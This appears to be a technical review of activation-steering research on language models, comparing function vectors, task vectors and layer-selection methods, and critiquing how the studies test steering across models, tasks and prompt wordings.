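The search on 32 prompts may have greatly inflated the winning score, but that doesn't matter because the researchers use the score only to pick a setting. They take their results from new prompts, so the search doesn't inflate them.

When the calibration set is small, the search can easily pick a setting that isn't the best, because each score has a standard error of almost nine points. The final score will then be lower than the method could reach. A researcher can reduce this risk by averaging each setting's score with those at neighbouring layers before choosing, since a score that is high by luck is less likely to have high scores at the layers next to it.

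The search chose layer 7 with a strength of 15 for Qwen, and layer 8 with a strength of 10 for Llama. Both layers are a quarter of the way through their models. The strengths aren't comparable with those in the GPT-J grids, which go up to 5, because the size of the change also depends on the length of the vector that the strength multiplies. The function vector for Qwen sums the outputs of three attention heads, and the one for Llama uses a single head, whereas a layer average contains the whole residual stream.

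Separate prompts don't remove every kind of selection. Shih and colleagues also used the calibration data to choose the task for each model, because they wanted cases where steering worked well. They point out that their experiment therefore shows how steering works when it is effective, not how often it succeeds.

On word tasks, a calibrated search takes little compute. Trying 224 settings on 32 words takes 7,168 short runs of the model, and testing the best one takes another 1,000. Trying all 224 on 1,000 test words in each of five repeated experiments takes 1.12 million runs, but Postmus and Abreu still needed less than 18 hours on one graphics card to sweep each combination of model and task.

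### Newer ways to choose the layer

Three methods try to replace or improve the layer sweep. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) introduces the Linear Accessibility Profile, which uses the logit lens to predict the best layer. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) trains a small network to pick a layer for each prompt. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers by the spread of the activation differences used to compute a steering vector.

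| Method | Tests on word tasks | Tests on behaviour | Result against a full layer sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Accessibility Profile | word prompts, but steered towards one fixed answer | a small demonstration on refusal | almost the same effect at about a thirtieth of the cost |
| Where to Steer | none | 13 multiple-choice behaviours, truthfulness and safety | 10–19% higher on the multiple-choice behaviours |
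| TopoSteer | none | six multiple-choice behaviours | no direct comparison |

None of these studies tests whether its method beats a plain calibrated sweep at making a model perform a word task.

#### The Linear Accessibility Profile

The main part of the profile is the accuracy of the logit lens at each layer:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{\text{prompts whose correct answer is the lens's top token at layer } \ell}{\text{all prompts}}$$

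Billa's rule is to steer at the layer where $A(\ell)$ is highest. Choosing the layer this way requires only one ordinary run of the model per prompt, without steering.

Billa tested the rule on arithmetic, geography, sequences, analogies and word transformations such as "The opposite of hot is". In each family of prompts, steering tended to have a larger effect at layers with higher lens accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 across several models. Some of this agreement arises because both measures rise with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation for Gemma 2 2B was 0.51.

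In that model, steering at the recommended layer was almost as effective as steering at the best layer from a full search. On the word transformations, it raised the target answer's probability by 0.243, compared with 0.244 at the best layer. But a much simpler rule, always steering at the second-to-last layer, did equally well in three of the five families and achieved 92% and 79% of the best effect in the other two. The profile works reliably only if the researcher excludes the last layer. When Billa included it, the recommended layer for geography was the last one, and steering there had almost no effect.

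The word test also differs from those in the rest of the literature. Billa's vector is the mean activation for four prompts whose answer is "thin", minus the mean for the other 502 prompts. Adding it to "The opposite of hot is" should make the model answer "thin" instead of "cold". The vector pushes towards one word, so the model needs few further layers to compute an answer. Steering worked best at layer 23 of 26 and had no effect in the middle of the model.

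On an ordinary word task, following Billa's rule would probably mean steering at much too late a layer, because Nadaf found that the answer usually becomes readable with the logit lens only many layers after the best layer for steering.

The profile may be more useful for predicting whether a concept can be steered at all. Across 24 pairs of concepts, such as metal and wood, the highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with the largest steering effect (0.86 to 0.91). Much of this correlation comes from concepts on which both the lens and steering fail. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

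The evidence on behaviour is limited. Billa steered a one-billion-parameter Llama model away from refusing, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Billa chose the layer by how well its activations separated the two kinds of prompt, not by the logit lens.

#### A different layer for each prompt

Gadgil and colleagues observe that the best layer varies between prompts, even for one behaviour. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best single layer for the behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

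Trying every layer identifies the best one for each training prompt. A small neural network then learns to predict that layer from a numerical summary of the prompt's text and chooses the layer for new prompts. Training used 40% of the examples, validation 10% and testing 50%.

The main tests cover 13 behaviours, including narcissism and willingness to accept correction, with two possible answers per question. The measure is steerability, or how quickly the model's preference shifts towards the target answer as steering strength increases. For each behaviour, the baseline uses the best single layer from a full sweep, so the comparison shows what the network adds to a sweep.

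With an ordinary steering vector, average steerability rose from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12%). The share of prompts that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen. Gadgil and colleagues also found gains in the newer Qwen3 32B and with vectors computed separately for each prompt.

Giving every prompt its own best layer would raise steerability much more, by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are an upper bound that can't be reached in practice, because finding the best layers requires knowing which answer is the target for each test prompt. The network achieves about a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen.

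In free text, the method also made steering towards safe answers more effective in both models. The truthfulness results are harder to interpret because the reported averages with the ordinary steering vector are identical for Llama and Qwen (0.715 without the network and 0.830 with it), which looks like a copying error.

#### TopoSteer

TopoSteer uses pairs of activations, one for an answer that shows a behaviour and one for an answer that doesn't. It subtracts one from the other to get a difference vector for each pair, then averages these vectors to get the steering vector. To choose layers, it puts the activations on a common scale, treats each layer's difference vectors as points, and measures the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. It steers at the layers with the longest networks.

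In one dimension, points at 1, 2 and 4 have a network of length 3. Moving them to 11, 12 and 14 leaves the length at 3, but doubling their spacing makes it 6. The score therefore measures how much the difference vectors vary and ignores their mean, except through the scaling step. This is an odd way to choose a layer, since a wide spread suggests that the average vector represents the examples poorly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score can rank layers in the opposite order to a measure of how well the two groups of activations separate. They don't prove that their ranking is better, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

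Those experiments cover six behaviours and five models, with 100 test prompts per behaviour. The table gives the probability of the target answer when steering at one layer, averaged over all models and behaviours. LayerNavigator is an earlier method that favours layers where the two groups separate well and the differences point the same way.

| Choice of layer | Probability of the target answer |
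|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Random layer from the middle third | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, with all differences scaled to equal length | 79.2% |

The equal-length version's lead over LayerNavigator comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5 3B. Without that model, the equal-length version averages 81.1% and LayerNavigator 81.0%. Across the 15 combinations of model and number of steered layers, the main version beats LayerNavigator seven times, loses seven times and ties once. The equal-length version wins ten times, loses four times and ties once.

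Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with a method that steers the model on 200 labelled validation prompts and learns which layers work for which inputs. That method reached 81.3%, against TopoSteer's 78.9%, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. Testing the layers gave better results than using the shape of the activations to predict which would work. Testing takes even less time on word tasks, where one token per word is enough.

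In an appendix, the same study shows how much searching on test data can inflate a method's score. Nguyen and colleagues tried many related scores, seven distance measures and four numbers of steered layers, and kept the combination with the best test results for each model and behaviour. The selected combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by an average of four points. LayerNavigator had only the four numbers of layers to choose from. The researchers acknowledge that the result is an upper bound chosen after the fact.

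## Do the results hold for other models, tasks and prompt wordings?

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on far more models than earlier studies and found that it often fails. Nadaf tested fewer models but more tasks and prompt wordings, and found that steering usually works. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the prompts reveal and in what each study counts as success.

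### Function vectors and task vectors on 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They tested task vectors on 29 of these models, leaving out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because of changes in the software library. Their 11 word tasks covered antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian. They tested each method on nine of these tasks, six of which were translation. None of the 11 tasks covered capitalising or plurals.

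For every model and task, they tried every layer. With function vectors, they also varied the number of attention heads from 2 to 1,024 and the steering strength from 0.5 to 64, giving up to 2,048 settings per task in a 32-layer model. For comparison, they ran a smaller search close to the original method, with a strength of 1 and either 2 or 16 heads (2 or 64 in models above 14 billion parameters).

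Their measure divides a model's steered accuracy on prompts without examples by its accuracy with five examples. A model that gets 80% right with five examples and 60% when steered has recovered 75% of its accuracy. The table shows how many model-task pairs reached each level at their best setting.

| Recovery of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
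|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors came close to five-example accuracy in only a fifth of the pairs. The full search raised this to about half, but 24% of pairs still recovered less than half of their five-example accuracy.

These percentages count pairs, so they don't show how many models failed on every task. A model with low recovery can also have improved substantially. If its accuracy rises from 0% to 30%, when examples would raise it to 80%, it recovers less than half of that gain but still improves by 30 points. Da Silva and colleagues write that a large number of models showed no improvement, but that statement also covers DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by contrasting a model's early and late predictions.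 DoLa did little for most of the ten models they tried it on.

Tuning helps partly because models differ in how many heads they need. On the capital-cities task, GPT-J came close to its best score with a function vector built from just two of its 448 heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector had little effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also tended to need 64 or 128 heads, while most other tasks did well with fewer. The ten heads that Todd and colleagues used are therefore a setting for GPT-J and don't show where models in general represent a task.

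Some of the apparent benefit of tuning is probably luck, because Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best settings and reported the highest score on the same 50 test words. At worst, this would inflate a score near 50% by about 24 percentage points in the full search and 17 in the default one. Because this inflation favours steering, it makes the low recovery rates more convincing.

Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests) improved function vectors on average but tended to make task vectors worse. Translation out of English was hard to steer in many models. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, and found nothing that consistently predicted failure. However, the models also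 differ in training data, and they could not vary one factor at a time.

### Twelve tasks on six newer models

Nadaf used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each of the 12 tasks has eight prompt wordings in four styles. The wordings for antonyms include "The opposite of hot is", "antonym(hot) =", "What is the antonym of hot?" and "Antonym relation: hot maps to". To make a steering vector, Nadaf took the mean activation over 15 prompts with five examples each and subtracted the mean for the same 15 words without examples. Nadaf calls this difference a function vector, although it isn't a sum of attention-head outputs.

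The table gives the steered accuracy, averaged over the eight wordings at the best layer and strength for each.

| Task | Llama base | Gemma base | Mistral base | Range over all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 89% | 95% | 82% | 82–98% |
| Plural | 85% | 100% | 94% | 85–100% |
| Antonym | 74% | 87% | 74% | 74–88% |
| English-Spanish | 83% | 90% | 82% | 80–91% |
| Country-capital | 67% | 93% | 24% | 24–98% |
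| Category (apple → fruit) | 9% | 90% | 32% | 9–90% |
| Synonym | 36% | 44% | 14% | 14–68% |
| Colour of an object | 36% | 52% | 58% | 36–72% |
| First letter | 36% | 61% | 57% | 36–78% |
| Capitalise | 41% | 72% | 3% | 3–87% |
| Reverse the word | 3% | 9% | 3% | 3–39% |
| Reverse the sentiment | 7% | 13% | 5% | 5–20% |

Steering works on the first four tasks in every model. Its accuracy varies most on the category task, which Nadaf calls hypernym, from 9% in base Llama to 90% in base Gemma. With five examples in the prompt instead, Llama also scores 9% and Gemma scores 92%. Steering does about as well as examples in both models, so the difference comes from how the models handle the task or how the program marks their answers, since a word can have several correct categories.

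Nadaf wrote down predictions before running any model, and many were far off. The prediction for past tenses was 35–55%, but the average over the six models was 91%. For capitalising, the prediction was at most 5%, and the average was 47%. Only the two reversal tasks came out nearly as badly as expected.

Unsteered accuracy was a better predictor of steered accuracy, with a correlation across the tasks of between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that steering redirects abilities a model already has and doesn't teach it new ones. That is plausible, but some of the correlation comes from how steered accuracy is scored. The reported score is the best over many layers and steering strengths, including strengths that barely change the model, so it will seldom fall below the unsteered score. This also weakens the paper's finding that steering lowered average accuracy on a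 task in at most 1% of cases.

All of these prompts name the task, unlike a bare word and a colon, so the vectors may contain less of the rule than their scores suggest. Nadaf takes activations for prompts that name the task and give examples, then subtracts activations for prompts that only name it. This should cancel much of what the task's name contributes and leave what the examples add, part of which may be the form of the answer. A base model might continue "What is the antonym of hot?" with a second question, and examples show it that a single word comes next. Adding a vector from another task would show how much of the gain comes from the answer's form.

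### Moving a vector to a new wording

Nadaf tested whether a vector depends on the wording it came from by applying each one to the other seven wordings of the same task, which gives 56 combinations per task and 672 per model. On tasks where steering worked at all, the average drop in accuracy was small, between 1.9 and 5.8 percentage points depending on the model. In base Llama, accuracy went from 73.8% to 74.4% on antonyms, from 89.2% to 79.3% on past tenses, and from 83.3% to 65.6% on Spanish translation, the worst case. Accuracy fell no more when a vector was moved between styles, such as from a question to symbolic notation, than when it was moved within a style.

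These scores are again for the best layer and strength. If Nadaf chose them separately for each combination, the result means only that some good setting exists for the new wording, and the old setting may no longer work.

The choice of prompt wording matters much more than whether the vector is moved from one wording to another. The table shows the best and worst wordings in base Llama when the vector comes from the same wording as the test.

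| Task | Worst wording | Accuracy | Best wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "hot has the opposite meaning of" | 10% | "Given the word hot, the antonym is" | 92% |
| Country-capital | "France's capital city is" | 22% | "country_capital: France →" | 88% |
| Plural | "cat in plural form is" | 16% | "The plural of cat is" and five others | 100% |
| Capitalise | "word in uppercase is" | 0% | "The uppercase version of word is" | 90% |

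In all four of these tasks, the worst wording is the one that begins with the input word. Three other tasks also have such a wording, but it isn't the worst for any of them. Still, the pattern suggests that a low score can come from the prompt's wording and have little to do with the task. A vector that works on its own wording also tends to work on others, with a correlation of at least 0.80 between the two accuracies in every model.

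Results are less favourable for prompts that don't name the task. Todd and colleagues took function vectors from GPT-J with their usual question-and-answer layout, then tested them on 20 layouts with different labels and separators. On prompts without examples, accuracy averaged 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points across layouts, compared with 57.5% for the original layout. On shuffled-label prompts, it fell from 90.8% to 76.2%. The 17.5-point loss on prompts without examples is at least three times the average loss in any of Nadaf's models, although Todd and colleagues describe the performance as similar and both accuracies are still far above the unsteered 6.2% and 32.3%. The studies differ in models, vectors and tuning, so the missing task name may not be the only reason for the larger loss.

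### One name for two capitalising tasks

Results on the capitalise task changed between studies. In a post about an earlier project with three tasks, Nadaf reported that steering base Llama 3.1 8B to capitalise words had 0% accuracy at every layer, steering strength and prompt wording tested. The instruction-tuned version reached only 11%. Moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected the post, so the only source for these figures is Nadaf's own account.

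The later study found 41% in the same base model and 73% in the instruction-tuned one, despite predicting a score near zero. That prediction was presumably based on the post's plausible explanation that language models work on tokens, not letters, so a change of letter case may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations.

The later study used new wordings, twice as many layers and a different set of prompts, so we can't be sure which change caused the different results. The wording alone could explain them, because base Llama's scores in the later study range from 0% to 90% depending on the wording. A researcher who happened to choose only low-scoring wordings would have concluded that the model can't be steered to capitalise.

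The term "capitalising" is also confusing because it means different things in different studies. Todd and colleagues capitalise only the first letter, turning "word" into "Word". Nadaf's prompts ask for the whole word in capitals, and the earlier post's example turns "hello" into "HELLO". The studies also mark answers differently.

| Study | Model | Required answer | What the program checks | Steered accuracy |
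|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J | Word | first token | 70.5% |
| Nadaf | Llama 3.1 8B base | WORD | whole answer within five tokens | 41.3% |
| Nadaf | Gemma 2 9B base | WORD | whole answer within five tokens | 71.8% |
| Nadaf | Mistral 7B base | WORD | whole answer within five tokens | 3.0% |

These scores are weak evidence about whether GPT-J is easier to steer than Llama, because a model can pass the first test with one correct token, while producing "WORD" in full may take several.

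The number of tokens may also help explain why Mistral does badly on this task, even with worked examples in the prompt. Its vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma. A tokeniser with a smaller vocabulary has to cut rare strings such as "ELEPHANT" into more pieces, so the model could reach the five-token limit before finishing a long word. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Mistral also does badly on capital cities.

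### Instructions, French and multiple choice

Changes to a prompt can be small, such as rewording a sentence, or large, such as presenting the same task with an instruction instead of examples.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) made function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used Llama 3.1 405B to write instructions for 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each. To choose the attention heads, they replaced the instruction with irrelevant text and looked for heads whose usual output restored the right answer. When prompts had neither instructions nor examples, the vectors raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50%. The vectors worked poorly in base Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because steering a third of the way through its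 layers doesn't suit that model.

The heads were mostly different from those that matter when the model learns from examples. The two kinds of prompt shared only four of their top 20 heads in each version of Llama 3.1 8B, and seven in each version of Llama 3.2 3B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit may come from stronger steering rather than extra information.

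Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format even more. They covered seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals and causes and effects, and presented each as English examples, examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They compared function vectors with what they call concept vectors. Both are sums of attention-head outputs, but they use different heads. For a function vector, a head qualifies if its output makes the right answer more likely. For a concept vector, it qualifies if its outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever their format. The score for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

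$$\text{score}_{\ell j} = \rho\big(\cos(a_{\ell j}(p),\, a_{\ell j}(q)),\; m(p,q)\big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are any two of 1,050 prompts, $m(p,q)$ is 1 if they show the same relation and 0 if not, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all such pairs. A head that responds in the same way to antonym prompts in English, French and multiple-choice form gets a high score. The heads selected by the two methods were almost entirely different, and the top five did not overlap in any model.

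Each prompt in the steering test contained three examples of one relation, then two English-French translations, then a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the new word. When the first relation was antonyms and the new word was "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. Steering was meant to make the models follow the first relation instead. The table shows which token's probability rose most with steering, and by how many percentage points.

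| Format of the prompts behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | part of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushes the model towards a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly reproduces the brackets around the answer letters. The concept vector gives "sweet" each time. This example covers only one word in one model, and Opiełka and colleagues used antonyms to tune the number of heads and the steering strength. Over all seven relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the prompt formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects across formats.

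Concept vectors hardly work on prompts without examples. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates, but they don't introduce a missing one. They would therefore score close to zero on the standard word test, even though they generalize better than function vectors when the format changes. A researcher who chose a method by that test alone would miss this advantage.

These results don't contradict Nadaf's finding that style makes no difference, because Nadaf's wordings vary only the question and always ask for a word as the answer. Opiełka and colleagues change the answer itself, to a French word or a letter in brackets, and the function vector carries that language or format over to the new prompt.

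### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains little of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic results, because all six of Nadaf's models are among the 36 that Da Silva and colleagues tested. The tasks probably explain some of it. Three of Da Silva and colleagues' nine function-vector tasks are translations out of English, which many models did badly on, compared with only one of Nadaf's 12. The vectors also differ, because Nadaf's contain a change in the whole residual stream, while a function vector contains only the output of selected attention heads.

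The prompts seem to matter more. The two studies share four tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and English-to-Spanish translation. Nadaf's data cover six models, giving 24 model-task pairs. The table shows Da Silva and colleagues' recovery measure for those pairs, alongside their own figures for all nine of their tasks.

| Recovery of five-example accuracy | Da Silva and colleagues, full search | Nadaf, with steering | Nadaf, without steering |
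|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 76% | 100% | 71% |
| At least 75% | 68% | 100% | 25% |
| At least 90% | 52% | 88% | 4% |
| 100% | 28% | 46% | 0% |

In 17 of the 24 pairs, Nadaf's models reached half of their five-example accuracy before any steering, because the prompt named the task. Steering still raised the share of pairs that recovered at least 90% of that accuracy from 4% to 88%, but accuracy before steering was much higher than it is when the prompt is a bare word. Two of the pairs test Mistral on capital cities, where the five-example score looks too low to be reliable, but leaving them out hardly changes the results.

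No experiment separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the vector. A researcher could separate them by testing both kinds of vector on both kinds of prompt in the six models that the studies share.

The studies also judge success by different standards. Todd and colleagues compare steering with the unsteered model, which makes GPT-J's rise of 52 points a clear success. Da Silva and colleagues compare steering with worked examples. Because Todd and colleagues tested only words that GPT-J gets right from ten examples, their scores are close to a recovery rate. Only two of their six tasks, capital cities and capitalising, reached 50% at layer 9, and none reached 90%. By the stricter standard, these results would look worse than even the average model-task pair at default settings in Da Silva and colleagues' study, though that study searched every layer and Todd and colleagues used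 one. The rise still shows that a vector carries information about a task, which was Todd and colleagues' main claim, but someone who wants to use the vector in place of examples needs the stricter standard.

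## What does a high score show about the model's inner workings?

Suppose that adding an antonym vector makes a model answer "short" to "tall:" and get most other test words right. One could conclude that the vector changes the answer, that it works because it is the vector for antonyms, or that it puts the model into the state it normally reaches when it works out the task from examples. Each of these claims needs its own test.

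| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the answer | compare accuracy with and without the vector |
| The edit is specific to the task | add other vectors of the same length |
| The edit recreates the state that the model itself uses | compare it with activations from a run in which the model does the task from examples |

High accuracy supports only the claim that steering changes the model's answer. A vector for another task might also have worked, and the steered model might reach its answers through a process that the unsteered model never uses.

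### Steering compared with the model's own activations

Shih and colleagues used function vectors to test the two stronger claims on past tenses in Qwen2.5 7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 64 new test words per model, they wrote a prompt with ten correct worked examples and a second version with the labels shuffled. Because the two prompts have the same content, any difference between their activations should come from the task that the correct examples show.

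They then ran the model on the shuffled prompt and edited its activation at the final token in several ways:

1. They replaced the activation with the one from the correct prompt, at layer 7 in Qwen or layer 8 in Llama and again at every later layer. This was the reference.
2. They made the same replacement at layer 7 or 8 only.
3. They added the function vector at that layer, at its calibrated strength.
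4. They added the function vector after shrinking it to the size of the natural change, which is the distance between the model's activations on the two prompts at that layer.
5. They added other vectors, scaled to the full length of the function vector.

For each test word, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer from the same task, such as the past tense of a different verb:

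$$M = \log p(\text{right answer}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer})$$

The effect of an edit is the average rise in $M$ it causes, divided by the average rise from the reference. An effect of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the edit works as well as the reference. The reference made the right answer the more probable one for all 64 words in both models. It raised $M$ by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 82 and 14 respectively.

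| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shrunk to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change for the same prompt, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
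| Function vector for the other task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the model's own activation into that layer achieved less than 2% of the reference effect in both models, so the function vector does not seem to work by recreating that activation. The function vector was also far larger than any change the examples produce there. Its length was 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and at natural size it had almost no effect.

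The effect appeared specific to the task in Llama but not in Qwen. In Llama, only the Spanish vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a translation vector and both enlarged natural changes raised the correct past tense at least as much as the past-tense vector did. A random vector had a weaker effect, so Qwen doesn't respond equally to every large change to its activations.

The measure may partly explain the result in Qwen. Both answers are past-tense verbs, so a vector could raise $M$ without containing the rule for past tenses. It could make the model rely more on the test word and less on the misleading examples, since "walked" is closer to "walk" than "sang" is. The result also doesn't show that Qwen is generally less selective than Llama, because the task, layer and strength also differed between the two tests.

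### The tested layer may be too early

Shih and colleagues studied only two settings, chosen because steering worked well there. Their one-layer replacement also changed activations only at the final token. The examples earlier in the prompt stayed shuffled, so attention heads in later layers could still attend to the wrong pairs.

The choice of layer may matter even more. The heads that supplied the function vectors appear to be in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, so the natural activation at layers 7 and 8 can't contain their output. Copying that activation may have failed because, by those layers, the model had not yet computed which task to perform. This would also explain why the natural change was so small.

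The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues support this explanation, because they are also natural activations copied in at a single layer, and they worked well. The test prompts in that study contained no misleading examples, and the researchers had searched for a good layer, so one natural activation can be enough in the right conditions. The function vector may supply at layer 7 something that Qwen normally produces around layer 17. Repeating the one-layer replacement at every layer would test this.

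The large size ratios also depend on the steering strengths, which were 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. If the reported lengths include these multipliers, as they seem to, the unscaled vectors were only about 5.1 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues tested whether the model quickly turns the added vector into a task state of its own. They added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If the model had converted the vector by then, the effect should have survived. For all 14 vectors they tried, taken from four word tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen or layers 18–25 of 32 in Llama before subtracting. The model therefore still depended on the added vector long after it had entered the residual stream. This fits the idea that the vector has its effect in later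 layers, which normally receive the output of those heads, but the experiment doesn't identify which layers use it.

Another test ruled out the idea that the vector is a general signal to give the correct answer. The models answered with one of two arbitrary labels, each correct in one version of the test. A general signal would favour the correct label in both versions, but once the models' preference for one label or the other was averaged out, the vectors pushed slightly towards the wrong one.

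### An edit that the model does use as a state

By contrast, Shih and colleagues built a test that let them check what a model did with an edited state. They trained a coding version of Qwen2.5 7B on a puzzle with eight states. The model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. They then changed part of the current state in the model's activations but left the written text unchanged.

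If the model computes from the edited state, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to that state under the puzzle's rules. The model gave this answer 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

In the first version of the puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next step in 64% of new examples, not far below the successful state edit's 80%. However, the function vector changed the activations by more than twice as much, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that the state edit used. Someone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the two edits for similar ones.

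Word tasks don't allow the same check. Once a model has turned "go" into "went", there is no next move with a known result.

### Can the answer be read from the activations?

Nadaf read intermediate activations with the logit lens and expected steering to fail wherever the lens could not reveal the answer. Nadaf compared the two on 12 tasks in each of six models (72 cases), counting the lens as successful if at some layer it ranked the answer's first token in the top ten for more than 10% of prompts, and steering as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%.

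Nadaf's stated rule uses the average steering accuracy across eight prompt wordings, but the published counts match those obtained using only the best wording's accuracy. The last column applies the stated rule to the paper's figures.

| Logit lens | Steering | Published count | Count using average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the answer | works | 58 | 53 |
| Doesn't show it | works | 10 | 9 |
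| Shows the answer | fails | 3 | 8 |
| Doesn't show it | fails | 1 | 2 |

Steering can therefore work where the lens shows nothing. Nadaf also reports that the opposite case, a readable answer with failed steering, is rare, but that depends on how the cases are counted. Using average accuracies, there are eight. Three of them involve reversing a sentiment, where the lens measure is a choice between two options, so a guess is right half the time.

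By either count, the lens hardly helps predict which tasks can be steered. In the published figures, steering works in 95% of cases where the lens shows the answer and 91% where it doesn't.

The most striking case is naming capitals in base Llama 3.1 8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy with the best wording but the lens found the answer for only 5.6% of prompts at its best layer. Nadaf concludes that the vector carries an instruction for later layers rather than the answer.

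Reading the steering vectors through the output layer supports this. If a vector pushed directly towards answers, many of its 50 highest-ranked tokens should be correct outputs for the task. On average, at most 3.5% of them were, even though some of the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy.

The gap between 88% and 5.6% is weaker evidence because the two figures come from different runs. The 5.6% lens figure comes from unsteered runs, in which Llama named only 8% of capitals, so it mostly confirms that the model was not about to name the capital. The scoring also differs. A steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while a lens result counts only if it gives the answer's first token immediately. Steering accuracy averaged 67% across all eight wordings.

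#### A puzzle in the steered runs

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered runs, which is a fairer comparison. For capitals in base Llama, the answer was in the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer. Such a low figure is hard to explain, because at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction. If Llama is about to write "Paris", "Paris" must rank first there. Either the model writes something else before the capital, such as a quotation mark, or the program looked for the wrong token.

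Nadaf's program probably checks for the wrong token in the first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten published cases. It looks for a letter without a space before it, but after a prompt such as "The first letter of apple is", a model would normally produce a token that includes the space. The lens could therefore miss the letter even when the model strongly predicts it.

In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, steering had the opposite effect on the lens. For the colours of objects, the share of readable answers rose from about 1% to 92%. Nadaf suggests that steering works in two ways: in Mistral it writes the answer into the activations, while in Llama and Gemma it changes how later layers process the activations. That is possible, but differences in tokens or answer format could produce the same pattern and need to be ruled out first.

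#### A trained probe

The lens could also miss information that the activations hold in a form the output layer can't read. Nadaf first added a simple trained correction for each layer, which rescales and shifts each component of the activation. This revealed the answer in only one of 14 cases. (The 14 probably include sentiment cases that the main count treats differently.)

Nadaf then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the answer from an activation, on 80% of each task's words in unsteered runs and tested it on the rest. A control probe was trained on the same activations with randomly assigned answers, to measure how well a probe can do without a real link between words and answers. The main probe counted as successful if it put the answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least five points.

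| Model | Task | Steering, best wording | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Country-capital | 88% | 6% | 40% | 13% |
| Llama base | Category | 40% | 2% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 96% | 5% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 100% | 8% | 91% | 35% |
| Mistral instruct | Country-capital | 54% | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama base | First letter | 46% | 0% | 33% | 31% |
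| Llama base | Colour | 48% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
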